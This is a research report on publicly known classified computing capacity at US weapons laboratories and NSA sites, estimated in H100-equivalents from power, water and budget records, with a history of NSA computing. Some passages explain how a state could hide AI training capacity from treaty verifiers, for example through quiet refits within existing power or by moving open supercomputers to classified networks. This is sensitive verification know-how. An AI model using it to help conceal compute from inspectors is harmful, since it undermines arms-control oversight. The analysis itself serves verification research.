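Mission will do only classified work, and Vision will be open to unclassified research, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). HPE will build both with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and Vera processors, if Congress provides the money. A third system, Veritas, will serve the laboratory's own research program.

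Nvidia put Mission at 2,160 Rubin GPUs, Vision at 1,298 and Veritas at 576, according to The Executive Brief's *Nvidia tells scientists agentic AI is taking over supercomputing*, which summarizes a press briefing. Vision's count is probably 1,296, because it has 648 accompanying Vera processors and the other two machines have exactly two GPUs for each of theirs. Nvidia says Mission will also have 2,300 standalone Vera processors for simulation.

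Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) rates a Rubin GPU at 35 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. That figure is for sparse calculations, so the dense speed is half that, 17.5 petaflops, or 8.8 H100e per GPU. The laboratory also advertises gains of 10 to 15 times over Venado's GPUs, but those figures are for running trained models.

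Mission therefore has a capacity of about 19,100 H100e, less than half of El Capitan's, with a twentieth as many chips. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take almost three months on Mission and 38 days on El Capitan.

Los Alamos has divided Mission into three parts. Ranger has only ordinary processors and will run the most complex simulations. Sandstone combines simulation with AI training, "including models with 500+ billion parameters". Starlight will mainly run AI models. Its two racks would hold 144 GPUs in Nvidia's standard design, or about 1,300 H100e.

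The schedule had Starlight arriving in November 2026, the other two parts in September 2027, and the whole machine starting classified production in March 2028. Los Alamos had earlier promised an operational machine in 2027. By the time Mission is ready, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP may be well behind the frontier.

### Room for more chips

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory could house considerably more AI computing than it does. Around 2012, its main computer hall had 30 MW for machines, according to the laboratory's *Terascale Simulation Facility*. By March 2025, the same 48,000 square feet of floor had 85 MW for machines, with further power for cooling, according to its *Description of Facilities and Resources*. The Energy Department had paid for new transmission lines and substations to power El Capitan, ExecutiveGov reported.

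When El Capitan draws its peak power, about 50 MW remains for everything else in the hall. If Livermore used all of that for new AI chips, it could add 38,000 H100e at the central conversion rate and at most 93,000 at the efficiency projected for 2026. Livermore could therefore triple its classified capacity, and a satellite would be unlikely to notice any change to the outside of the building except extra cooling.

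Los Alamos has published less about its power supply. In 2019 it asked for bids on an 18 MW system, Crossroads, according to insideHPC's *LANL Solicits Bids for 18 MW Crossroads Supercomputer for Delivery in 2021* (2019). Mission, which will replace Crossroads, probably needs less than 18 MW, so electricity is unlikely to limit its size.

The Department of Energy's *CX-034617* (2025), an environmental notice from September 2025, proposes an additional classified data center. It would consist of one or more standalone buildings for server racks, because two existing data centers lack the power, cooling and space for expected growth. The public summary identifies those centers only as buildings 703-44A and 707-C. The likely location is the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which processes tritium for warheads and uses a building-numbering scheme that fits these numbers. The department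 does not confirm the location in the summary.

The notice gives no capacity in megawatts. It refers to "IT/OT" needs, meaning office systems and the computers that control industrial equipment. A tritium plant has many of both, so the project is weak evidence of new AI training capacity.

### Training AI on the laboratories' own data

NNSA officials say openly that they want to train AI on classified data. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's simulation program, told Sandia Lab News that the agency would need a lasting ability to train and "consistently retrain" models on its classified datasets. Under the Genesis Mission, a government program to apply AI to science, NNSA has asked AI developers and cloud companies for ideas on developing AI in classified settings and preparing data for training. The program also plans to use AI to search archives of classified experiments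 and weapons tests, according to Scientific American.

The best-documented project is tiny by commercial standards. According to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025), the three laboratories have built a prototype model called Chandler. They used federated training, in which each laboratory trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the model, so staff can benefit from one another's documents without exchanging them.

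The project starts from existing models. In slides from August, Sandia National Laboratories (2026) lists Meta's Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Sandia initially contributed about 150 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The team also used about 2 billion tokens of public scientific papers to compare federated with ordinary training.

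Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training the largest Llama model on one pass over Sandia's data would therefore take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which El Capitan could perform in about two seconds. Even the strict treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring only for runs at least about 160 times larger.

Training a 500-billion-parameter model of the kind Los Alamos has in mind for Sandstone from scratch would take about 10 trillion tokens, by the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, and some 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the earlier assumptions, Mission could finish in under a month. But 10 trillion tokens is more than 60,000 times Sandia's initial dataset, so nearly all the text would have to come from public sources. Los Alamos has not said it plans to train the model from scratch, and it could instead mean to adapt an existing model of that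 size, which would take little computing.

Livermore expects simulations to generate the training data for the "vast majority" of its AI uses, because in many weapons-related fields there is no other way to get enough. Many of the resulting models will be surrogates, small networks that imitate part of a physics code and run much faster. Others will steer whole series of simulations. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that NNSA used Venado and El Capitan to help design an experimental vehicle with AI, then dropped it from 32,000 feet in two successful flight tests in May.

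None of these projects amounts to training a frontier model, but they give the laboratories staff who know how to prepare data and run training jobs on classified machines. A verifier would also have to distinguish a large undeclared run from a growing number of legitimate small ones.

### Could an open machine move behind the fence?

The Energy Department's other large supercomputers are used for open science. Frontier is at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Aurora is at Argonne in Illinois, neither of them a weapons laboratory. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025, is adding machines designed for AI. By July 2026 the program had more than $5 billion in federal commitments (Burt 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Its first supercomputer, Lux at Oak Ridge, went live in November (Amir 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*).

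Argonne is due to get much larger systems. gentic.news' *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science* describes Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice, with 100,000 Rubin GPUs. By Los Alamos's chip ratings, Equinox would have a capacity of about 25,000 H100e and Solstice about 880,000, 20 times that of El Capitan.

These machines are open, but the program behind them is not purely civilian. NNSA's laboratories belong to the program's consortium, and one of the program's official challenges is to design weapons faster. A treaty partner might reasonably ask whether the government could use such a machine in secret.

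Venado and El Capitan are the precedents for moving a supercomputer to classified work. Los Alamos installed Venado in 2024 for open research and moved it in early 2025 to a classified network, where it now runs OpenAI models, according to NNSA (2025). Both were already at weapons laboratories with secure buildings and cleared staff. Tuolumne would be the easiest to move next, since it has the same design as El Capitan and shares its data center. Vision would be similarly easy to move once it is installed beside Mission.

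Solstice would be harder to switch to classified work, because Argonne would need to secure the building, cut the machine off from outside networks, replace or clear the people who run it, and turn away its scientific users. With enough urgency a government could probably do this in months, but hundreds of researchers would notice losing their access. The main risk to a treaty is therefore the smaller open machines at the weapons laboratories, which a state could switch in weeks with fewer people noticing. Declarations should list these machines alongside the classified ones.

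### The total in December 2026

As of December 2026, the known classified machines at the three laboratories have about 47,000 H100e. The laboratories' unclassified machines add about 5,300, and El Dorado, whose status is unclear, adds another 1,500. If Starlight arrived on schedule, Los Alamos has another 1,300 H100e that are not yet in classified production. El Capitan's exact chip count is uncertain, but using the 43,808 chips given in Livermore's facilities description would lower the classified total by only about 700 H100e.

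If Congress funds the Los Alamos systems and the laboratories retire no current machines, the classified total will reach about 66,000 H100e by March 2028. Including the unclassified machines and El Dorado, the three laboratories would have about 89,000 H100e, roughly a tenth of Solstice's planned capacity.

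## What is publicly known about the NSA's computing sites

The NSA has two large computing centers whose power supply is on the public record, one in Utah and one at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. If the agency filled both with H100-generation chips, the two sites could run about 96,000 H100e, twice the classified capacity that outsiders can identify at the weapons laboratories. The real number is probably much lower. The NSA has been secretive about its computers since the codebreaking machines of the Cold War, and it does not publish chip counts. Outsiders have to rely on evidence about its buildings from budget requests, construction contracts, water records and a few interviews.

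### The Utah Data Center

The best public record of the Utah Data Center is a construction request that the Department of Defense sent to Congress in February 2011. It specifies a "technical load" of 65 MW, which is the power available to the computers, not including cooling. The department put the total cost at $1.53 billion, including $649 million for electrical systems and $56 million for the building shells. Press reports usually give $1.2 billion, the figure in the National Security Agency's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011). This probably covers only the main construction contract, for which Dark Reading's *Army Awards $1.2 Billion NSA Data Center Contract* gives the same amount.

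Published figures for the total size of the NSA's Utah Data Center range from 1 million to 1.5 million square feet, but the computers occupy only about 100,000 square feet. Miller (2009), in *More on the NSA Utah Data Center*, reported that the rest was for offices and technical support, and that the power would come in two phases of 30 and 35 MW.

Most descriptions of the center's purpose emphasize storage. *Delivering resilient data center infrastructure to support Utah’s growing digital economy*, by the engineering firm Jacobs, calls it "a storage facility", and the journalist James Bamford, who has written three books about the NSA, compared it to an external hard drive. Lonny Anderson, then the agency's chief information officer, said in an NPR report carried by WFDD that the center also backs up other NSA sites. He said the agency could copy data across the four halls, use one hall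 for testing, and keep some "flex room".

The Defense Department's request, however, called for a building that could support "state-of-the-art high-performance computing devices". This is weak evidence about what the NSA installed, because the department used the same sentence in its request for Fort Meade. The physical specifications are more informative. The halls have 65 MW for 100,000 square feet, or 650 watts per square foot, about the same as Livermore's main supercomputer hall had around 2012. The floors can carry 1,200 pounds per square foot, and the cooling system supports both air-cooled and water-cooled equipment. The NSA could therefore run supercomputers in Utah, even if it first filled the halls with disks.

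Press estimates of the center's storage capacity range from William Binney's 5 zettabytes to 1 yottabyte, 200 times as much. Anderson rejected attempts to calculate the capacity from the floor area. The center's power supply is also too small for either estimate if the data is stored on hard disks. A large disk in 2013 held about 4 terabytes and drew roughly 7 watts, so 5 zettabytes would have required 1.25 billion disks and almost 9 gigawatts, over 130 times the center's technical load.

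The Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026) lists the center at 54 MW, based on commercial directories, public permits and news reports. It does not explain the difference from the older official design figure of 65 MW, which seems the better basis for a ceiling.

### Estimating the Utah center's workload from its water use

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The Utah center removes much of that heat by evaporating water, so its water use is a clue to how heavily its computers are used. KSL's *New Utah NSA center requires 1.7M gallons of water daily to operate* reported before the center opened that it could need up to 1.7 million gallons a day.

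The city of Bluffdale, which supplies the water, at first refused to release the actual figures. The NSA argued that they should stay secret for national security, according to ThinkProgress' *NSA tries to keep its water use a secret*, but in March 2014 a state committee ordered the city to publish them. The center used more than 128 million gallons between June 2021 and May 2022, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Yes, data centers use a lot of water* (2022), and more than 126 million between October 2024 and September 2025, according to Grist. The later figure averages about 345,000 gallons a day, a fifth of the forecast maximum.

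Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so the water would remove an average of about 36 MW if all of it evaporated. KSL's *NSA's Utah Data Center nearing final inspection* reported a plan to use a third of the water to irrigate local parks, which would reduce the figure to about 24 MW. This suggests that the computers run at roughly half their design load or less, although air also carries away some heat, especially in winter.

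Other comparisons give different estimates of the center's power use. The Gardner Institute's rule of thumb is that a 100 MW data center uses 2 million liters of water a day. By that rule, the NSA's water use would mean its center was running at its full 65 MW. But DataBank's nearby Granite Point campus, which the institute lists at a combined 46 MW, used only 7.7 million gallons in the same year, about a twelfth of what the rule predicts for its capacity. The NSA had little reason to save water, at least in the early years. It paid $2.05 per thousand gallons when other large customers paid $3.35, according to Techdirt's *Utah State Records Committee Orders City Of Bluffdale To Reveal Data* (2014), and Bluffdale's city manager said in a KSL report that the agency could use "a lot more water and pay the same amount".

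Water use is thus a poor guide to how much power the center uses, but it may be a better guide to changes in power use. The two annual water totals differ by less than 2%, so the center probably did not add a large amount of heat-producing equipment between 2022 and 2025. Electricity bills would be much better evidence, but the only public figure is a 2013 forecast of $40 million a year. At a constant 65 MW, that works out to about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plausible price for a large customer, so the forecast probably assumed a full building.

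### Fort Meade

The NSA chose Utah for a new data center partly because it was running out of electricity at Fort Meade. Route Fifty's *$1B NSA 'spy' center underway in Utah* (2011) reported that power had constrained the agency's operations there since 2006. Harvey Davis, the NSA's director for installations and logistics, said in Alabama Public Radio's *Amid Data Controversy, NSA Builds Its Biggest Data Farm* that the availability and low cost of power had put Utah at the top of the list.

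The agency nevertheless built a second large center at Fort Meade, High Performance Computing Center-2. In *High Performance Computing Center (HPCC), Fort Meade, MD* (2011), the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers sought builders who could deliver a 60 MW data center with about 50,000 square feet of computer space. By the time work began, the plan had grown to 70,000 square feet and completion was due in 2016, according to the National Security Agency's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for Computing Center* (2013). The Defense Department budgeted $861 million for it. The text of TechSpot's *NSA wants to build $896.5 million supercomputing center* gives $895.6 million, which matches the department's figure plus $35 million for planning and design.

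*High Performance Computer Center (HPCC) 2*, from the center's builder, Kiewit, lists a 30,000-ton chiller plant, which can remove about 105 MW of heat, and a substation rated at 160 megavolt-amperes. Both are much larger than a 60 MW load needs. The difference is probably spare capacity, because the Corps wanted the building to keep running during maintenance, though the substation also has to power the chillers. If the NSA gave up that reserve and the building's wiring allowed it, the computers could perhaps draw closer to 100 MW.

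Fort Meade seems to have much less backup power than Utah. Kiewit lists 21 MW of generator and battery backup at Fort Meade, about a third of the site's technical load, while Jacobs says Utah has backup for its full technical load. A database that analysts search around the clock needs constant power, but a long calculation can restart from its last saved point. Fort Meade is therefore the more likely site for the NSA's supercomputers and for any large group of AI chips.

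The National Security Agency's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025) asked Congress for $455 million toward a new operations building at Fort Meade, partly because the existing and leased space available to the agency had "insufficient power and cooling infrastructure". The new building would have 760,000 square feet, mostly for offices and operations floors. The request does not give a power load for computers, so it is not evidence of another supercomputing center.

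### San Antonio and the smaller sites

In the same request, the NSA asked for $500 million to buy the campus it rents in San Antonio, Texas. The 100-acre campus has about 953,000 square feet of buildings, including a data center. The agency wanted to reduce its reliance on leases and remove any risk of the property coming under foreign control. It planned to complete the purchase in September 2026.

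The request does not give the data center's size or power supply. The campus total cannot be used to estimate either, because it includes offices, a warehouse and a visitor center. The price does not help much, because it covers land and existing buildings.

The NSA has also had smaller data centers in Hawaii, Colorado and Georgia, according to WFDD. Budget documents show some of the spending on power at its outlying sites. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2013 Budget Estimates* (2012) include $30 million for a powerhouse at Buckley Air Force Base in Colorado, and TechSpot reported a $68.6 million request for a generator at Menwith Hill, the agency's listening station in England. These amounts suggest much smaller sites than Utah, where $649 million was budgeted for electrical systems, but outsiders cannot convert them into megawatts without knowing what equipment the money paid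 for.

### Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, best known for open science, also has buildings for secret work. The claim that the NSA uses one of them, the Multiprogram Research Facility, comes mainly from Bamford's reporting for Wired, which *NSA Decryption Multipurpose Research* (2014) reproduces. One of his sources was a former NSA computer expert. Bamford wrote that the five-story building cost $41 million, covered 214,000 square feet and opened in 2006. Some 318 scientists, engineers and other staff worked there on codebreaking with fast computers and other classified projects.

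The architect's page, Ware Malcomb's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL)*, gives a similar size, 218,000 square feet, but describes the building as flexible laboratories and offices and does not mention the NSA. The price also suggests that the building was not meant for a very large computer. Fort Meade's center cost about $14 million per megawatt of technical load. At that rate, $41 million would have paid for only about 3 MW, even if none of it had been spent on the offices. The laboratory could have paid for extra power separately, but there is no public figure for the building's power supply.

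Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Government Computing Facility* describes a much larger classified computing center planned nearby, with about 329,000 square feet, two data halls, and 70 to 100 MW of power and cooling. The building would meet SCIF standards and have room for several generations of supercomputers. The laboratory calls it a "strategic partnership project", the Energy Department's term for work a laboratory does for an outside sponsor.

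Neither the fact sheet nor the laboratory's procurement notice names the customer, and no other public document appears to. The NSA is an obvious candidate if Bamford's account of the older building is right, but the fact sheet refers to defense, intelligence and strategic deterrence, which would fit several agencies. Until better evidence appears, the facility should be counted as planned classified computing capacity but not as an NSA site.

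In its procurement notice, Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated the construction contract at $200 million. It expected to invite bids in October 2026 and award the contract in March 2027. The estimate works out to $2 million to $3 million per megawatt, compared with $14 million at Fort Meade and almost $24 million in Utah, so the contract probably covers only part of the project. The sponsor may be paying for much of the electrical and cooling equipment separately. If construction takes two and a half years, as it did at Fort Meade, the building could open in late 2029.

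### How many AI chips the power could support

The power supply at three of these sites limits how much AI training capacity each could have. The table below estimates that limit using three conversion rates. The lowest estimate assumes the usual 130 MW per 100,000 H100e, and the highest assumes the 54 MW projected for the most efficient chips of 2026. The middle estimate assumes about 88 MW, the projected rate for a commercial data center under construction in the same part of Utah. Epoch AI's *QTS Eagle Mountain* (2026) projects that this data center will have 347,000 H100e and 304 MW for its computers in the third quarter of 2027.

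| Site | Power | H100-generation chips | At QTS Eagle Mountain's efficiency | At the best efficiency projected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Data Center | 65 MW | 50,000 H100e | 74,000 | 120,000 |
| High Performance Computing Center-2, Fort Meade | 60 MW | 46,000 H100e | 68,000 | 111,000 |
| Government Computing Facility, Oak Ridge (planned) | 70–100 MW | 54,000–77,000 H100e | 80,000–114,000 | 130,000–185,000 |
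| Multiprogram Research Facility, San Antonio and smaller sites | Not public | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The first column of estimates is slightly too low for the two NSA centers, because their technical loads exclude cooling, while the 130 MW figure includes it. The middle column is probably the best guide to what the NSA could achieve with new chips, since it compares the centers' power for computers with the same measure at a real site.

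With 50,000 H100e at 35% utilization, the Utah center could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 67 days. With 74,000 H100e, it would need 45 days for that run, or 225 days for one the size of Grok 4's. Either capacity would be relevant to frontier training, judged by a typical leading model of 2026.

The Government Computing Facility would probably hold newer chips than those in the table. If efficiency kept improving 1.34-fold a year after 2027, the building could run about 143,000 to 205,000 H100e when it opened in late 2029. Leading commercial sites will have grown a great deal by then, so the sponsor would not necessarily be any closer to the frontier.

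### Why the NSA probably has far fewer

The ceilings assume that all available power goes to AI accelerators and their supporting equipment. That would leave no power for storing data and backing up other sites, the Utah center's main known jobs, or for other kinds of supercomputing at Fort Meade. Some codebreaking may also run on specialized chips of little use for training AI models.

Filling the Utah center would also have been expensive, since 50,000 H100e at $35,000 each would cost $1.75 billion, more than the building did. The Defense Department expected other budgets to provide $192 million for equipment and utilities, which would buy about 5,500 H100e if all of it went to chips. Actual spending could have been higher, because the classified intelligence budget could pay for computers that don't appear in a construction request.

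Both centers date from before the H100, so any large stock of modern AI chips would have arrived in a later refit. The NSA has had time to replace its original machines at least once, but outsiders don't know what it bought. The intelligence agencies' request in 2026 for money to buy AI chips suggests they did not have as many as they wanted.

If accelerators used between a tenth and half of the power at the two centers, the NSA would have about 10,000 to 48,000 H100e of the older generation. No public record supports any particular share, but half seems high for an agency with so much other work to run.

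### What a refit would look like from outside

A refit that needed more electricity would probably appear in public records. The National Security Agency's *Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2015), a public, unclassified budget, included a request for $33.7 million for new power feeders at Fort Meade. The Department of Energy's notice about the data center probably planned for the Savannah River Site also disclosed its shortage of power and cooling. A refit in Utah would also involve other bodies. According to the National Security Agency's *NSA awards a multi-year IDIQ umbrella contract*, the agency hired a state-created public corporation to provide the site's original power, water and sewer infrastructure. Satellite images might also show new cooling equipment.

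A rise in water use at Bluffdale would be another clue, as long as someone keeps requesting the records. Utah passed a law in 2026 that requires large data centers to report how much water they take, but the Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting* notes that the law exempts those operating before July of that year. If the NSA installed a cooling system that recirculates water, consumption might also fall even as the computers got much faster.

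A refit would be hardest to detect if it stayed within the existing power supply. Each of Utah's four halls has about 16 MW if the load is evenly divided. At QTS Eagle Mountain's efficiency, one hall could run about 18,500 H100e, nearly as much computing power as Los Alamos's planned Mission supercomputer. That would take only about 2,100 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, or 30 racks. If the NSA removed enough old equipment to make room, the site's electricity and water use might hardly change, and it would not need a new substation or building. Outsiders would be more likely to notice the chips in transit from the factory than after they arrived.

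## Cold War codebreaking computers and the end of the government lead

The NSA and its predecessors bought computers early, and by the late 1960s the agency probably owned more of them than anyone else. If a secret agency led the world in computing then, treaty partners might fear that one could lead in AI now. Declassified histories only partly support the claim that the NSA led. The agency had some powerful machines before most other customers, and it had specialized codebreaking devices with no obvious commercial equivalent. But it depended on a computer industry so small that one government customer could shape it. By 2025, companies owned about 80% of known AI supercomputing capacity.

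### Wartime machines

US Army and Navy codebreakers began using punched-card machines widely around 1935. These machines could sort, compare and count data stored as holes in cards. By the end of the Second World War the codebreakers had installed 750 of them, according to *History of NSA General-Purpose Electronic Digital Computers* (Snyder, 1964), a detailed internal account that the NSA released only in 2004.

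The codebreakers also had machines for particular ciphers. National Cash Register built the Navy's Bombe, which deciphered messages from the German Enigma machine. When Japan surrendered, the Navy's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, was building electronic machines with twice as many vacuum tubes as Britain's Colossus, according to ETHW's *The Navy Codebreakers and Their Digital Computers*. (Tubes were the switches of early electronics. Colossus, which British engineers built to break another German cipher, has a good claim to be the first electronic computer.)

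The American machines were larger but not general-purpose computers, because they lacked the working memory to store and change a program. The historian Colin Burke argues in NSA's *It Wasn't All Magic* that the war was the obstacle, because the codebreakers always had an urgent cipher to deal with and the government would not pay for long-term research.

### Atlas and Abner

The codebreakers got the idea of a general-purpose computer from academic researchers. In the summer of 1946, Navy mathematician James Pendergrass attended lectures on computers at the University of Pennsylvania, then wrote a report proposing that the Navy acquire one. The resulting machine, Atlas, drew heavily on designs from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and MIT. Engineering Research Associates, a company in Minnesota, delivered it on December 8, 1950. It had about 2,700 tubes and cost about $950,000.

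Atlas was one of the first computers in the United States, but others came before it. Britain's EDSAC had already been running for more than a year. The codebreakers ran their first successful computer job in July 1950 on a machine at the National Bureau of Standards, as Snyder described in a separate article.

Army codebreakers built their own computer, Abner, for about $600,000 and finished checking it in April 1952. Abner was more original than Atlas and had an instruction, nicknamed "Swish", that ran two streams of text past each other and counted the places where they matched. Codebreakers make such comparisons constantly, and an ordinary computer needed many steps for each one. Snyder wrote that Abner could do some of the agency's work more efficiently than computers with faster circuits. But it was very hard to maintain, and its tape drives and printer often failed.

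### Nomad, Solo, Lightning and Harvest

The NSA, created in October 1952, soon had more material than it could process. In the mid-1950s, listening posts sent it 37 tons of intercepts a month, according to NSA's *Key Role in Major Developments in Computer Science*, a short declassified history. Raytheon was already working on Nomad, a machine meant to sort data on this scale. The agency canceled Nomad in June 1954, after spending about $3.25 million, because it was late, over budget and likely to be obsolescent on delivery.

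Snyder put part of the blame on the agency, which had too few technical staff to supervise the contract. Secrecy made things worse. Raytheon's project manager failed to get a full security clearance, so the agency had trouble explaining why it wanted some features.

Solo, a desk-sized computer with transistors instead of tubes, was more successful. The NSA hired Philco to build it in 1955. The agency planned to order 40, but only one was built. It cost $1 million, arrived in March 1958 and took about another year to debug. Philco sold the design as the Transac S-1000, which Snyder called the world's first commercial transistorized computer.

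By then the agency's highest priority was breaking Soviet ciphers. A study led by former president Herbert Hoover recommended an effort similar in scope to the atomic bomb project, and President Eisenhower approved Project Lightning, which was supposed to produce a super-fast computer. IBM, RCA, Remington Rand and others researched faster circuits under contract, including switches that worked at very low temperatures. The NSA lists advances in components but no finished machine. Snyder believed Lightning had done more than any other project to bring about computers whose basic operations took billionths of a second, but the contractors could use what they learned in their own products.

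Harvest, which IBM built for the NSA, was the most ambitious of the specialized computers. Snyder and Howard Engstrom, who led the agency's research, opposed it because they thought the technology wasn't ready. Harvest entered service in 1962. It cost more and ran more slowly than planned, and it was very difficult to use. According to the agency, its tape system, Tractor, was the first that could store and retrieve data fully automatically. Harvest also had special units for processing streams of text, an idea that came from Abner's Swish. The NSA used the machine until 1976, perhaps because nothing on the market could do the same work or because rewriting its programs would have been too much trouble.

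| Machine | In use | Builder | Cost | Compared with machines elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 1950–1959 | Engineering Research Associates | $950,000 | More than a year behind EDSAC |
| Abner | 1952–1960 | Army codebreakers | $600,000 | Ahead in comparing texts, but unreliable |
| Nomad | Canceled in 1954 | Raytheon | $3.25 million | Never finished |
| Solo | 1958–1963 | Philco | $1 million | Among the first with transistors; soon on sale |
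| Harvest | 1962–1976 | IBM | Over budget | Ahead in automated tape storage |
| Cray X-MP | 1983–1993 | Cray | Not stated | Arguably the most powerful at first |
| Frostburg | 1990s | Thinking Machines | $25 million | One of the first highly parallel computers |

### How far ahead the agency was

The NSA's best-supported claim is about quantity. By 1968 it had over 100 computers covering five acres. It says nobody else in the country, and "probably in the world", had so many advanced machines. In a passage quoted in Fox News' *Declassified govt report details decades of NSA computer spying*, Burke was almost as confident that the agency had been the largest single user. But many of those machines were commercial models from IBM, UNIVAC and other companies, so other customers could buy the same technology.

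The NSA's claim to have had the fastest computer is strongest for 1983, when it had a Cray X-MP that could perform 420 million operations per second after an early upgrade. The agency also says it bought the first Cray-1, in 1976. These claims come from the agency's own history, which praises its record and contains mistakes. It describes the X-MP as the first supercomputer Cray delivered to a customer, which is hard to reconcile with the 1976 purchase. It also gives Abner a memory of 16,000 words, apparently confusing it with Atlas, while Snyder gives 1,024.

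Even if the NSA did get the first X-MP, its lead would have lasted only until Cray filled its other orders. The agency kept the machine for ten years, and its replacement was six times as fast. Frostburg, a CM-5 built by Thinking Machines, was much faster still, at 65 billion operations per second. A single Nvidia H100 can perform about 500 times as many operations per second, even in double precision.

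### How secrecy worked

When the NSA paid manufacturers to develop new machines, it kept its purposes secret but helped spread the technology. The NSA calls itself a "silent partner" of the computer industry. Engineering Research Associates sold near-copies of Atlas and its successor. Nomad's design led to an early Honeywell computer, and the agency's staff suggested improvements that IBM made to its 700 series. Outsiders could therefore buy much of what the agency had without knowing who paid for the early work or what it was for.

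Hardware for a single task was easier to keep secret, since no company had a reason to sell it. Snyder explains that the agency wanted such hardware because a special machine is faster at its job than a general-purpose computer with equally good components. The general-purpose computer breaks every problem into elementary operations, while the special machine can have circuits that do the whole job at once. But special machines were expensive and took time to build, and the target might change its cipher in the meantime. In 1954, agency planners proposed attaching special devices to a general-purpose computer, which would handle storage and printing for all of them. Harvest's designers made room for such attachments.

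The same approach continued with chips. From the early 1980s until the end of the Cold War, the NSA processed intercepted telemetry on Rissman, a system that combined custom hardware with three ordinary Intel processors. Much less is public about chips for codebreaking. The NSA history notes that the agency has "a great demand for microchips" because of its supercomputing facility, but the agency redacted the text that follows. Any lead in this area could have been large, but outsiders cannot measure it.

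### Why the lead ended

In the early 1950s, a single order from the codebreakers could make a computer company financially secure. Ten years later, businesses were buying computers in large numbers, so manufacturers could spread the cost of a new design over many customers, while the NSA usually needed only one or two copies of a machine. In the mid-1960s, the NSA began to buy standard computers alongside its own designs and to write special software for them. Eventually, as the NSA acknowledges, the industry's progress was no longer directly connected to codebreaking.

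AI moved computing further into private hands. In 2019, the leading AI supercomputer was a government machine, Summit at Oak Ridge, with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with more than 50 times Summit's performance. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% to 80% over the same period. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold, so the ratio between them doubled about every two years.

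These figures come from public sources and cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. They exclude secret machines, so they probably understate the government share, but the error is unlikely to change the overall conclusion. If the NSA had filled both of its large computing centers with H100-generation chips, it would have had less than half as much computing power as Colossus alone.

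The gap has probably widened since. Epoch AI found that total private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year and public capacity 1.8-fold. If those rates held for another year, the private share would have reached about 86% in 2026. Amazon's data center for Anthropic in Indiana has about 16 times the capacity of El Capitan, the largest known classified machine.

One government purchase could still narrow the gap. Solstice, the machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory, would have more capacity than the Indiana site has now. But it is meant for open science, and company sites will have grown by the time it runs.

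### Could an agency get ahead again?

Secretly building a lead in AI hardware today would be much harder than building one in computers was in the 1950s. Army engineers assembled Abner from purchased parts and made some critical components themselves. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and no intelligence agency is known to make any. An agency that designed its own AI chip would probably have to send the design to TSMC or one of its few rivals, where staff would see the order. Matching even El Capitan would take tens of thousands of H100-class chips.

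Large numbers of custom chips can nevertheless escape public notice. Pilz and colleagues had limited data on Google's AI chips because the company uses them internally and publishes little about where they are. If a company can keep its chips out of view without secrecy laws, an agency with a cooperative supplier might too, at least on a modest scale.

Chips designed only for codebreaking would add little or nothing to a state's AI training capacity, because a circuit for testing cipher keys can't do the matrix multiplication that training requires. They could still complicate verification, because a building's electricity use would not show which kind of chip was inside.

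Secret algorithms are a more serious possibility. Abner outperformed faster computers because its designers understood a particular problem better, and the same could happen in AI. If an agency found a training method that needed a tenth as much computing as public ones, El Capitan could produce in six months a model that would take others about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly twice the highest outside estimate for any model of 2026. Such a discovery would be hard to make in isolation, though, because AI companies run huge numbers of experiments to find better methods and have far more computing power for them than any known classified program. An agency could more easily get the methods from the companies.

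### The request to pause cryptography research

Events in late 2026 suggest that private companies have caught up with the NSA, or are close to doing so, in part of its specialty. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and said they were not an immediate threat to the public.

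VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal the results. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused the work at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei was less sure that all three had complied, and the joint statement does not announce a pause.

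In the 1950s, the NSA gave companies problems and ideas they could not have got elsewhere, but by 2026 companies were bringing discoveries to the agency. The NSA had also come to depend on their models. Defense One (2026) reported in June that the NSA's red teams, which test defenses by attacking them, had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos because their permission came through one of Anthropic's own programs.

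The request doesn't prove that the NSA had fallen behind, because an agency that already knew about the weaknesses and was using them to read foreign communications would also want the companies to stop. VandeHei's report that the news "spooked" the NSA suggests that the agency was surprised, but it may instead have been alarmed by how quickly others were catching up. Either way, at least two private companies could independently make discoveries that the country's main codebreaking agency wanted to control.

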